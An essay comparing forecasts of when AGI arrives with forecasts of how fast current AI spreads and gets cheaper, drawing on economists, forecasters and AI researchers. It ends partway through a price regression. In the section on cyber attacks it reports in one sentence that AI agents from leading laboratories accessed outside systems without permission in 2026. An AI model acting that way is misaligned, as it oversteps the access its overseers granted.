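# Forecasting AI by the Path to AGI or by the Spread of Current Systems

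## What the two kinds of forecast try to predict

Most forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) are one of two kinds. An AGI forecast gives a date for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI able to do most or all of the cognitive work that people do. A diffusion forecast gives dates for when existing AI will be cheap and when most firms or households will use it. Some investors and technology writers think it is better to forecast the spread of existing AI, since nobody has a theory of how far away AGI is. Critics answer that nobody predicts uptake well either, and that better systems will replace today's AI before it has finished spreading.

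In *Ways to think about AGI* (2024), the technology analyst Benedict Evans compared AI research with the Apollo programme. Apollo's engineers had a theory of gravity and knew how far they had to go, but nobody knows why large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, work so well or how much further they can improve. So nobody can plot ChatGPT and people on the same chart and extend a line from one to the other. By default, Evans expected these models to become "just" more software and more automation, as earlier waves of AI had.

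The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Three AI Pills* (August 2026), agrees that existing AI matters a great deal, and writes that its effect would be "Internet big" even if it never improved. But he thinks it is clearly a mistake to plan on that assumption, because capabilities will keep growing. He also thinks that people who call AI too expensive for some use forget how soon the same level of intelligence will cost orders of magnitude less.

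### Four dates for one task

To handle a motor insurance claim, for example, someone has to read the driver's account, check the policy, estimate the damage, decide on a payment and write to the customer. At least four dates matter if AI is to do this work.

1. Some AI can do it. Capability means what an AI system can do when someone sets it a task, whether or not anyone uses it for that task. A trial on a few thousand old claims would settle this date, once somebody had fixed the error rate that counts as a pass.
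2. The ability is cheap. The comparison is with what an insurer pays a claims handler for the same work, and the AI's side of the bill includes the wages of the people who check its decisions.
3. Half of insurers use it. Diffusion is the spread of a technology from first availability to routine use, and the adoption rate is the share of a stated population that uses it, by a stated measure. Both the population and the measure make a difference: half of insurers could be running small pilots while people still handled 99% of claims.
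4. Output or employment changes. Insurers might employ fewer handlers, or keep them all and settle claims faster.

The dates will often fall in this order, but they don't have to. A large insurer may buy an expensive system early to learn from it, and managers who expect automation may stop hiring long before half the industry has automated anything. A task can also count as feasible before anyone has built a system for it. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in the autumn of 2023. They told respondents to call a task feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could get AI to do it within a year, and to ignore whether any laboratory would want to.

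An AGI forecast predicts when AI will be able to do nearly all tasks, so it is largely a forecast about the hardest ones. If the threshold is 95% of tasks, AI reaches it only when it can do the hardest tasks in that 95%, even if it could do the rest long before. A diffusion forecast instead considers tasks that AI can already do and predicts when using AI for them will be cheap and when firms will adopt it.

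The number of such tasks keeps growing. In late November 2026, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first on their test of 206 professional tasks, in fields from chip design to law, though they judged it bad at software engineering. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Anthropic reports that its rival model, Claude Fable 5.2, scores 89.3% on OSWorld 2.1, a test of operating ordinary computer programs. Kan and colleagues also note that many tasks are already not worth the price of Fable 5.2. A cheaper model might bring adoption closer for those tasks even if a stronger one may not.

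### How far the AGI bar moves

Investors have set one of the lowest bars for AGI. *2026*, an essay from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, defines AGI as "the ability to figure things out" and says it "is here, now". The firm calls this definition functional and does not claim to offer a technical one. One of its tests is whether a customer can "hire" an AI agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps without instructions for each. The essay estimates that agents could work reliably for about half an hour.

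A stricter standard comes from psychologists' tests of human ability. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) require an AI to match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They divide human cognition into ten broad abilities, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing, and weight each at 10%. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57%. Both scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to keep what one has learned from recent experience. A high total can hide this gap, and Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system scoring 90% without such memory would still have a form of amnesia. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the definition does not settle whether it is enough for a system to perform when someone prompts it.

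The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) sets an even higher bar. AGI must be commercially available and cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour to run. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the job's economically useful non-physical tasks. The median expert on the institute's panel gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists and, if so, a median date of 2050. Multiplying that 80% by the 50% chance implied by a median date gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050.

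One answer is that AGI is here, and the other is that it is a generation away. Sequoia's partners and the institute's panel could reach those answers without disagreeing about what any existing system can do, though they may well disagree about the technology too. The same problem affects any list of AGI dates. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*, from June 2026, puts Elon Musk's "by end of 2026" in the same column as Andrej Karpathy's "a decade out". Readers cannot tell from the dates alone how much of the gap comes from different views about the speed of progress and how much comes from different definitions of AGI.

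Superintelligence is a higher bar than any of these. Hendrycks and colleagues define it as AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest.

Some definitions of AGI include price, which complicates the division between the two kinds of forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute allows AI to cost up to five times as much as human labour. Grace and colleagues asked when machines could do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers". *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* sets the threshold at AI that can cost-effectively replace people in more than 95% of economic activity, including jobs that do not exist yet. Forecasters who use these definitions are predicting both when AI will be capable enough and when it will be cheap enough. Hendrycks and colleagues leave cost out, and say that their score does not directly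 predict automation or economic diffusion. They use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for systems that do almost all tasks, including physical ones, more effectively and affordably than people.

None of these definitions requires that anyone has actually replaced the workers. Grace and colleagues told their respondents to "Think feasibility, not adoption," but some probably didn't manage to. The respondents' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every *task* by 2047, but a 50% chance that they could do every *occupation* only by 2116. The two dates should be close, since an occupation consists largely of tasks. Grace and colleagues do not know what caused the gap of about 70 years. One possibility they raise is that some people read the question about occupations as a question about adoption, despite the instruction. If so, even AI researchers confuse when a machine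 could do the work with when employers would let it. The questions also differed in other ways; for instance, respondents to the occupations question first had to think about particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon.

### Which target matters and which can be predicted

Arguments about the two targets often confuse which event matters more with which event people can predict better. Evans's argument is about prediction. Even if he is right that nobody can put a good date on AGI, it might still matter more than any other event. Zvi's argument is mostly about importance. He could be right that anyone who plans only for today's AI is preparing for the wrong future, without anyone being able to predict when AGI will arrive.

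Evans's argument also has a gap, because the lack of a theory of AGI implies nothing about how well people can predict adoption. He expects that over a decade models will get more efficient and "the chips will be everywhere", but he gives no figure that anyone could check. To show that diffusion is more predictable than the path to AGI, someone has to compare the errors of both kinds of forecast.

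A good forecast of one date also does not provide the other. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* argues that regulation and entrenched interests could delay adoption across the economy while progress towards AGI continued, as long as they did not delay AI research itself. An adoption forecast could then be accurate every year without predicting what the laboratories were about to release.

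### What makes a forecast good

Predictability, for a question that can be settled, means that forecasts made a given time ahead have small errors and are well calibrated.

Forecasters measure errors about AGI in years, but they usually measure errors about adoption in percentage points. Suppose a forecaster expects 40% of insurers to use AI for claims in 2028, and the figure turns out to be 30%. The forecast is off by ten points. If adoption reaches 40% only in 2030, the forecast is also off by two years, which can be compared with an error about AGI. The two forecasts must also look equally far ahead, because next quarter's adoption rate is easy to predict, and predicting it correctly is little evidence that someone can forecast anything ten years ahead.

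When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. A common measure that rewards calibration is the Brier score, (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, while a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. One score shows little about a forecaster's skill, so a record needs many questions, but AGI under any one definition arrives only once. Forecasters can build a record on substitute questions, such as the 39 narrower tasks that Grace and colleagues also asked about. Adoption offers more cases, in different countries, industries and years, although one recession or price cut can affect many of them together.

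A well-calibrated forecast can still be too imprecise to use. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a 25% chance that it would arrive by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. That 26-year range may accurately reflect what they know, but it is too wide for most decisions about a factory or a pension fund. Forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. Grace and colleagues asked half their respondents for the probability that AI would reach a milestone by given years, and the other half for the years that matched given probabilities. For machines that outperform people at every task, the first group's answers put the 50% point 34 years away, and the second group's put it 17 years away.

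Finally, people must be able to check whether the forecast came true. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects most AGI definitions partly because they can't be measured. The Forecasting Research Institute avoids this problem by asking its panel, so AGI counts as having arrived when most of the panel says it has. Hendrycks and colleagues offer tests that people can mark by hand, and accept that different markers may give different scores.

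A diffusion forecast such as "AI will be everywhere by 2030" is as hard to settle as "AGI will be here by 2030". A usable version would name the population, the kind of use and the survey used to settle it. Sempere (2023), in *AI safety forecasting questions*, separated questions that a forecasting tournament could handle from those that nobody could resolve with reasonable effort, and called the boundary "fairly arbitrary".

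### Where the dispute came from

No single exchange started the dispute. The investor Daniel Gross published his list of "AGI trades" on 14 January 2024, according to TBPN Digest's *Daniel Gross's 2024 AGI predictions scored two years later* (2026). Despite the label, Gross supposed only that the next model would be able to accept a task, work on it for a while and return a result, and that everyone could hire 1,000 such agents. He asked what to do in such a world, with questions about energy, copper, Taiwan and India's software exports. The answers depend more on how much AI people use than on whether it surpasses them. Evans's essay followed later that year, and Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, compared AI to electricity and the internet. By April 2026 investors were treating slow uptake as an opportunity. At the conference described in Sequoia's *AI Ascent 2026*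 (2026), the firm's partner Pat Grady advised founders to exploit the "diffusion gap" between what models can do and what the Fortune 500 has deployed. The blogger Scott Alexander uses the same phrase for the time between when AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and when it does half of them.

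## The argument for forecasting the spread of current AI

The case for forecasting diffusion joins claims that different people make for different purposes. It has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Existing AI, fully used, would already change much of the economy. Zvi thinks so, and so does Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects AI. Lambert (2026), in *When will average people feel AI's impact?*, calls AI as fundamental to knowledge work as electricity.
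2. AI has effects when people use it, not when someone invents it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor built *AI as Normal Technology* around this claim.
3. AGI is not an event that anyone could observe and then act on. Narayanan and Kapoor hold this too.
4. Prices and adoption follow familiar curves, so people can forecast them. Evans assumes something like this, and Zvi does so for prices.
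5. Forecasters should therefore put their effort into the spread of existing AI.

None of these writers asserts all five. Zvi accepts premise 1 but rejects the conclusion. Narayanan and Kapoor come closest to the conclusion in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), where they write that more effort should go into the deployment of AI than into worrying about how fast it develops. But they mean the effort of policymakers and organisations, and they put little trust in forecasts. They write that AI's social effects in three to five years are "anyone's guess", even counting only the spread of current capabilities, and they think technical progress is easier to predict. They do say that users change their habits slowly but predictably, but they consider institutional reform much more uncertain, so these two, who are among the best-known advocates of slow diffusion, accept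 only part of premise 4.

### The stages between a method and its effects

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish laboratory work on AI from what happens in the rest of the economy. Invention means developing new AI methods, such as large language models. Innovation means turning those methods into products that people and firms can use. Adoption is the decision to use a product, and diffusion comes last. In later slides, they divide diffusion into early adoption and a slower stage called adaptation, and give each stage its own measure and speed limits.

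| Stage | Example from programming | How to measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods and capabilities | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around the same ideas |
| Products and applications | AI code editors | Studies of how much the product helps its users | Capable models can be unreliable, and the last part of the work is hard |
| Early adoption | Individuals make simple apps with AI | Surveys | Users have to learn, and mistakes can be dangerous |
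| Adaptation | Software made for each person or team | Economic indicators | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

A good score at one stage is weak evidence about the next. AI can pass the bar exam, but lawyers do not spend their days answering exam questions, so a law firm learns little from that result about whether a legal product is worth buying. People may also not use an ability that is already available to them. Narayanan and Kapoor report that nearly a year after the release of "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, hardly anyone was using them. Use then rose dramatically because GPT-5 chose the model automatically. The example also counts against expecting slow adoption, since one product change removed a barrier that had lasted almost a year.

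Adaptation takes longest. In a keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) described how factories adopted electricity. In a steam factory, gears and belts carried power from one enormous engine to every machine. Owners first replaced only the engine with an electric one, which did not work. Electricity became useful once they realised they could send power wherever they wanted it and arrange the building around an assembly line. They also had to train, hire and fire workers differently, under new labour laws. Working all this out took 40 years. Narayanan expects AI to follow a similar course, and thinks adaptation has not really started even in software engineering, where workers took up AI early.

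Narayanan and Kapoor think safety concerns already slow the spread of AI by decades in work where errors can hurt people. They compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit another crime. Most of these systems relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old, and none used a modern design such as the transformer, which underlies large language models. One of their examples, a tool the software company Epic built to predict sepsis, seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. The team behind *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon far surpasses people, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The team calls the examples a relic of the 2010s, when AI was good for little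 else.

Evidence from individual sectors suggests that AI can come into use in years rather than decades, at least before organisations begin adapting to it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, coding assistants became widespread among software developers within one to four years of release. Medical AI that matches human diagnosis in research settings often needs another three to five years for regulatory approval, clinical integration and physician training. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept both figures, because a hospital can use a diagnostic tool every day without reorganising around it. In that case, their "decades" apply to the full benefits of AI, and a forecast of how many hospitals use it could come true much sooner.

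### What full use of existing AI would change

Lambert says AI is as fundamental to knowledge work as electricity, "or quickly will be so", given the improvement he expects in agents over the next 18 months, so his comparison relies partly on AI that does not exist yet. He estimates that knowledge work is roughly half of the US economy, and sees few effects of AI on the rest of life. During a few weeks off for his wedding, he used AI only for search and for creative jobs such as a seating chart. Earlier industrial revolutions gave ordinary households cheap clothing, sewing machines, indoor plumbing and better light, and he can find nothing comparable from AI so far. He describes the industry as being in the first five years of a 50-year diffusion process, and thinks the average American's daily life will very likely look much the same at the end of it.

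A rough calculation suggests how much full use might raise productivity. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study which found that 40% of US adults were using generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The corresponding gain in labour productivity was 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Both ends of that range imply that people produce about 25% more per hour when they use AI. If the same gain applied to half of all working hours, using Lambert's share of the economy as a stand-in for the share of hours, the result would be a one-time rise in productivity of 12.5%. An economy growing at 2% a year takes about six years to grow that much.

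The true figure could be lower, because people presumably started with the tasks where AI helps most. It could also be higher, because AI has improved a lot since August 2024 and the calculation leaves out what firms would gain by reorganising, which produced the largest gains from electricity. On these numbers, premise 1 is plausible for office work, but the change would be closer to a good decade of growth than to a second industrial revolution.

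Widespread use of AI may also have less effect than such sums suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that most knowledge work now goes through the internet, which would have sounded crazy in the internet's early days, but that the effect on productivity has been small. Some professions shrank drastically, but most absorbed the new tool. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point about radiology. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would obviously outperform them within five years. Official projections now show the profession growing for decades, even though Narayanan and Kapoor know of no identified ability in which radiologists still outperform AI.

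Their own theory does not need premise 1. They describe a world whose AI is far more advanced than today's, and they expect effects to arrive gradually even if capabilities advance rapidly. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they object to readers who adopted their view because GPT-5 was disappointing, and they add that a breakthrough tomorrow should not count against the view either. This separates them from anyone who wants to forecast the spread of *current* AI, because if diffusion takes 50 years, most of what spreads in that time will be systems that nobody has built yet.

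### Cowen's reasons for a slow take-off

The economist Tyler Cowen also expects AI to change the economy slowly, mostly because of how people and machines work together. In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, Cowen (2025) starts from the "cost disease" that William Baumol and William Bowen described. When an industry becomes more productive, its products get cheaper and its share of the economy tends to shrink, while the share of slowly improving industries grows. Much of US output already comes from slow, inefficient sectors that the government runs or subsidises. Cowen expects these sectors to adopt AI late or use it badly, and to make up a larger share of the economy as AI makes other sectors more efficient.

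He adds that the slowest step in a process limits the whole. If AI produced ten times as many good ideas for drugs, patients would not get ten times as many drugs until the US Food and Drug Administration could approve them faster. If discovering a drug takes four years and testing and approving it takes eight, even AI that made discovery instantaneous would only cut the total from twelve years to eight.

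Cowen makes a more extreme version of this point using the O-ring model of production, in which the worst performer sets the productivity of a whole team. In a team of people and AI systems, the worst performers will soon be the people, and most of the extra machine intelligence will go to waste. He notes that people with higher IQs earn only modestly more, so adding intelligence to a workplace may not raise its output much.

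These arguments are strong as long as people remain in the process. Cowen makes an exception for specialised calculations in which the machine does not have to collaborate with anyone. People who expect rapid diffusion think this exception will grow. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, reports their reasoning that a highly capable system might adapt itself to an organisation, learn on the job and solve its own deployment problems, none of which existing AI does well. An insurer would not need to redesign its claims department for such a system, just as it does not for each new employee. Narayanan replies that factory owners also expected electric power to be a drop-in replacement. But an electric motor could not rearrange the factory, and the two sides disagree about whether AI will be able to do the equivalent.

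Cowen's remaining evidence is historical. Electricity arguably took up to forty years to spread, though he expects AI to spread faster. Economic growth in North America has rarely been far from 2% a year since 1600, for reasons he calls somewhat mysterious, and he warns against confidence in any forecast far from that figure. He guesses that AI will add half a percentage point a year to growth, which would leave the economy about 16% larger after 30 years than it would otherwise have been. A one-off productivity gain of 12.5%, spread over 25 years, would add about the same amount each year, so an increase of that size would not require AI much better than today's.

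The *AI 2027* team distrusts this use of history. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* explains why by citing an article Cowen himself wrote on 3 March 2020, which described two camps in the debate about the new coronavirus. "Growthers" extended the curve of infections, while "base-raters" relied on how seldom the world changes quickly. Cowen did not know which camp was wiser, though he wrote that his concerns were rising. The growthers were right. Their success shows that a long stable record can fail as a guide when a forecast would be most useful, but one pandemic does not show that extending exponential curves usually gives the right forecast. The team partly concedes this by mentioning the Halley's Comet scare of 1910.

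### Effects that need few users

Premise 2 is hard to dispute in its weakest form, because AI has no effect if nobody runs it. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that many readers find their thesis almost tautological. But the argument for forecasting diffusion depends on the stronger claim that large effects come only after *wide* use, and a few hundred users would be enough to produce some large effects.

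The *AI 2027* team argues that the most aggressive adopters set the pace, and that Narayanan and Kapoor look only at the most conservative ones. A hospital that wants a sepsis tool has to hold meetings, pay a supplier and train its staff, but a doctor can open ChatGPT without asking anyone. The team cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. It also argues that hours of use are a poor measure of importance. When the US government announced new tariffs in April 2025, several media outlets suggested that officials had taken the formula from a chatbot, which the government denied. Whether or not that happened, one official could have shaped the tariffs in a single chatbot session, and no adoption survey would have shown it.

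In the team's scenario, the adopters that matter most are the AI laboratories, the government and the military. Laboratories have the least to slow them down because they face little regulation, their staff are skilled at using AI, and they use their newest models immediately. If those models make AI research faster, capabilities can rise while insurers and hospitals are still running pilots.

Anthropic's figures suggest that such use is growing quickly. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so the figure depends partly on the judgement of the systems it describes. The figure also doesn't measure how much faster research has become. Even if the 26% were a share of working time,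 and AI reduced that time to nothing, research would go only about 35% faster, because the remaining 74% would take as long as before. Cunningham and colleagues (September 2026) found that the feedback loops are not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration.

Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports a post in which Meta's chief AI officer warned that forthcoming models could automate AI research and improve themselves beyond human abilities. This is a prediction by someone in the business rather than a result. Narayanan and Kapoor's *At a glance* lists their August 2026 essay on two case studies, titled *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*.

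Their main reply, which does not depend on what agents can do now, is that AI that improves its own design would still face external limits, such as laws, the time experiments take, and the need to learn from real use. Their example is self-driving cars. Better cars could drive in more realistic conditions and collect better data, which improved the cars again, but this loop took over two decades because nobody could safely put large numbers of unreliable cars on the road. The *AI 2027* team answers that a teenager learns to drive in a few months. The team thinks the cars needed decades because they learned so little from each mile, and that AI may come to learn from data at least as efficiently as people do.

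That answer works better for driving than for medicine. A system that learned more from each patient would need fewer patients, but a trial that follows them for five years would still take five years. Much AI research avoids this wait because researchers can run experiments on computers, although computing power is limited. So Narayanan and Kapoor's speed limits support the slow forecast most strongly in the sectors where they collected their evidence, and least strongly inside AI laboratories. Narayanan now allows for this. In his 2026 keynote, he defended the framework as correct "unless and until" a discontinuity arrives, for instance through AI that improves itself. But he denied that any laboratory milestone could suddenly put everyone out of work.

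Cyber attacks are a second case in which a few users can do great harm. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that an attacker can skip the slow process by which organisations adopt technology. In 2026, AI agents from leading laboratories themselves accessed outside systems without permission. The journalist Derek Thompson accepts Narayanan and Kapoor's account of slow effects on jobs, but thinks that such risks make AI abnormal and justify extraordinary government action.

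Narayanan and Kapoor reply that their view of misuse depends on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more and on how much society invests in resilience, and that it never depended on slow diffusion. They oppose trying to keep dangerous abilities out of circulation, because rivals can match the leading models within months. This is a serious position on policy, but it doesn't support premise 2 for these effects. Most defenders are organisations with budgets and approval procedures, so slow adoption could make the harm worse. Anyone forecasting attacks needs to know what AI can do, who can get hold of it, and how fast hospitals and utilities put better defences in place.

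### Whether anyone could act on AGI

Premise 3 would make even a correct date for AGI useless. Narayanan and Kapoor argue for it by contrasting AGI with nuclear weapons. A nuclear explosion leaves no doubt that the bomb works, so everyone could recognise when the Manhattan Project had reached its goal. The bomb also had immediate effects, contributing to the end of the Second World War and changing relations between states. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AGI to have neither a recognisable arrival nor immediate effects. In their view, no particular level of ability has special significance, so people could disagree for years about whether a system counted as AGI. A company that announced AGI would also still have to turn it into products, which other firms would then have to adopt. They conclude that the announcement would give businesses and policymakers no reason to act differently.

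Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck that inspectors can monitor, whereas the main techniques for building AI are widely known. In May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor argued from this difference that a regime for keeping advanced AI in a few hands would constantly erode.

A threshold can be worth forecasting even if it is blurred. Those who favor forecasting the spread of current AI are right that nobody will be able to name the day AGI arrived, since people define it so differently. But nobody can observe the start of a recession when it happens either, and firms still cut their spending when economists predict one. A forecaster can also replace the word AGI with something measurable, such as a particular score on a particular test or the share of a laboratory's research that AI carries out alone.

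Narayanan and Kapoor similarly plan to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares AI agents on benchmarks, into an early warning system for when agents cross thresholds that matter in the real world. They consider such thresholds necessary for large effects but not always sufficient, and they stress that the project is meant to measure the present, not to predict. Still, if a warning is useful when agents cross a threshold, knowing a year in advance would be useful too. Premise 3 therefore holds against forecasts of a vague date for "AGI" but not against forecasts of particular capabilities.

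### How long after AGI the world would change

Whether a forecast of AGI is useful also depends on what would happen after AGI arrives. Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, thinks most of the disagreement is now about this (*Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, 2026). A decade ago, people argued over whether AGI was 20 years away or more than a century. Today, she writes, even many people who do not worry much about catastrophe expect AGI within five or ten years. She suspects that they also expect AI to take a very long time to transform the world.

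The usual term for the second wait is take-off speed, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined as the time from AGI to superintelligence. Because both of those terms are vague, Cotra proposes measuring progress in physical technology instead. The baseline is the average rate at which human scientists and engineers improved batteries, materials, spacecraft and similar technologies over the past 20 years. If AI could do all of their intellectual work in 2028, how many years of progress at that rate would each calendar year then bring?

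The classic fast view is that AI first improves itself for some months with little visible change in the physical world, then produces centuries' worth of technology in months, weeks or days. The view that specialists call slow is that AI must also automate physical work, including chip factories and everything else it runs on, so change is more gradual and people see signs of it earlier. Even then, the world becomes unrecognisable within years. Cotra thinks most sceptics expect no take-off at all, with automated science making research modestly faster or merely keeping it from stagnating. She cites Cowen's half a percentage point as an example.

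Cotra's yardstick shows when each kind of forecast would be useful. If one calendar year after AGI brought a century of progress, the date of AGI would be the most important thing to know, and a forecast of how many insurers use today's models would soon be useless. If it brought one and a half years of progress, firms and governments would have time to watch and adjust, and the rate of adoption would matter more than the date of AGI. Cotra does not show which is right. She also warns that people with the very shortest timelines are often predicting a milder kind of AGI, so they seem to expect a longer take-off than they do.

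The two teams have since set out their shared views in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). Both accept that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI", which they define as AI that can do virtually everything people do as well as top humans, but faster and cheaper. Until then, they expect that when AI automates one part of AI research, other bottlenecks will remain, so progress will accelerate but not dramatically. They also expect industries to hand over tasks gradually, as they come to trust the systems and build what is needed to use them. Both teams agree that strong AGI would not be normal at all if it were developed and deployed within the next decade.

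They still disagree about how anyone would reach strong AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor regard it as a property of a system together with its environment. They think nobody can build it in a laboratory, because it would have to learn from the real world at the real world's pace. *AI 2027* predicts that gradual progress will speed up sharply once AI fully automates AI research. Kapoor and colleagues also quote Narayanan and Kapoor's admission that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this would be more likely if AI achieved recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI keeps building better AI.

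The joint statement grew out of a two-day workshop in July 2025. Participants looked for strong disagreements about the near term and were surprised to find none. Both teams expected most existing benchmarks to saturate within a few years. They also thought that in 2029 AI might still fail to book a flight on an ordinary website, and that most people would still have jobs. The *AI 2027* team barely agreed that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029.

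Both teams expected that in early 2029 AI would not be able to discover new science independently, which already looks doubtful. Less than a year after they wrote this, Lambert asked how many Americans would care that OpenAI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics. The teams could still be right if "independently" excludes work that people choose and check, or if mathematics does not count as science. Even if they were wrong, the error is about capability, and there is no comparable counterexample to their expectation of gradual adoption.

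The two teams expect much the same until 2029, so events before then will do little to show which of them is right about the decades that follow. A firm planning for 2028 can therefore put off the question of take-off speed. It needs to know how much today's AI abilities will cost by then and how many of its competitors will be using them.

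## When AI of a given ability becomes cheap

The price of a fixed capability is the price, at a given date, of a set level of performance. To measure it, researchers choose a score on a benchmark, a standard set of questions or tasks. They look for the cheapest model on sale that reaches the score, and repeat the search at later dates. AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text usually a little shorter than a word. Suppose a large model reached the score in 2023 for $30 per million tokens, and a small one reached it in 2025 for 30 cents. The price of that ability fell 100-fold in two years, even if the large model still costs $30.

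METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, defines the price of an ability more exactly, as the smallest expenditure at which an AI agent reaches the chosen score. If the agent never reaches the score, the price is not finite, so an ability has a price only once some AI has that ability.

### Why the price falls

Better chips do more computation per dollar, and better algorithms need less computation for the same answer. In a "mixture of experts" model, for example, only part of the model runs for each token. Developers have also learned to get the same performance from smaller models by training them on far more text than researchers once thought worthwhile, or by distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one.

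Competition cuts the sellers' margins as well. The venture capital firm a16z attributes much of this to open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone with the hardware can run them. Several hosting companies can then sell access to the same model, and none can charge much more than it costs to run.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) separates the causes of the price decline by looking at open-weight models. It assumes that their prices mostly follow the cost of running them, so the decline in those prices reflects technology rather than shrinking margins. Dividing that decline by the fall in hardware prices leaves a factor of about three a year, which the paper attributes to algorithms, broadly defined to include distillation and better training data. The total fall was five- to tenfold a year, so hardware and competition together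 contributed a factor of roughly 1.7 to 3.3.

Some of these causes will run out sooner than others. A seller can give up its profit margin only once. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that the savings from fitting software more closely to particular chips are always limited. a16z thinks the decline may slow. Demand can also keep prices up even while costs fall. In June, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply. Supply is growing quickly too. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

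Open-weight models also limit how long one company can be the only seller of an ability. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months since January. The gap was 8 points on its index of general capability, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag varies by task, and was about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. In 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less. These figures show how soon other sellers could offer an ability, though the first open-weight model to reach it may still be expensive to run.

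### How fast it has fallen

Estimates of how fast the price falls vary widely. Epoch AI measured the decline in the price per token of matching leading models' scores on six benchmarks. For GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions, the price fell 40-fold a year. Across all the scores, the annual decline ranged from ninefold to 900-fold. The median was 50-fold, or 200-fold when only data since January 2024 were included. Epoch warned that the fastest declines were also the most recent, so it was less clear that they would last.

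Executives and investors usually quote a lower figure. a16z estimated in 2024 that the cost of equivalent performance falls about tenfold a year. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, claimed the same rate in February 2025 for the cost of using a given level of AI.

Gundlach and colleagues reached a similar figure with more careful accounting. They collected the lowest price that any host charged for each model between April 2024 and November 2025, and multiplied it by the number of tokens the model used to complete each of three benchmarks, which covered graduate-level science questions, competition mathematics and software repairs. They estimated that the cost of achieving a given score fell five- to tenfold a year, counting only models that no earlier model had beaten on both cost and score. When they included every model, the decline was almost half as large. The software estimate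 is the least certain because it rests on only 19 models.

Gundlach and colleagues say their estimate is lower than Epoch's because they count the extra tokens that newer models use, leave out the unusual first year or so of the market, and have almost ten times as many models per benchmark. The rate also depends on the score chosen. On the science questions, the cost of reaching the highest range of scores fell 31-fold a year, while the cost of reaching the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. Prices may fall fastest soon after AI first reaches a level of ability, when the only model that can do the work is large and expensive. If so, today's most advanced abilities will get cheaper quickly at first, but anyone who extends that early rate for a decade will predict prices that are far too low.

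The estimate with the slowest price decline covers the whole market, not just the cheapest models. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) first tracked each model's list price from month to month. Those prices fell by only 7% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, because sellers seldom cut the price of an existing model and instead release a better one at a similar price. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics also tracks existing products to measure software prices, so official price statistics may miss most of the decline.

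To correct for this, Zhu combined 4,605 benchmark scores into one estimate of capability for each model, and then used a regression:

log *p* = *α* + *βθ* + *δ*ₜ + error

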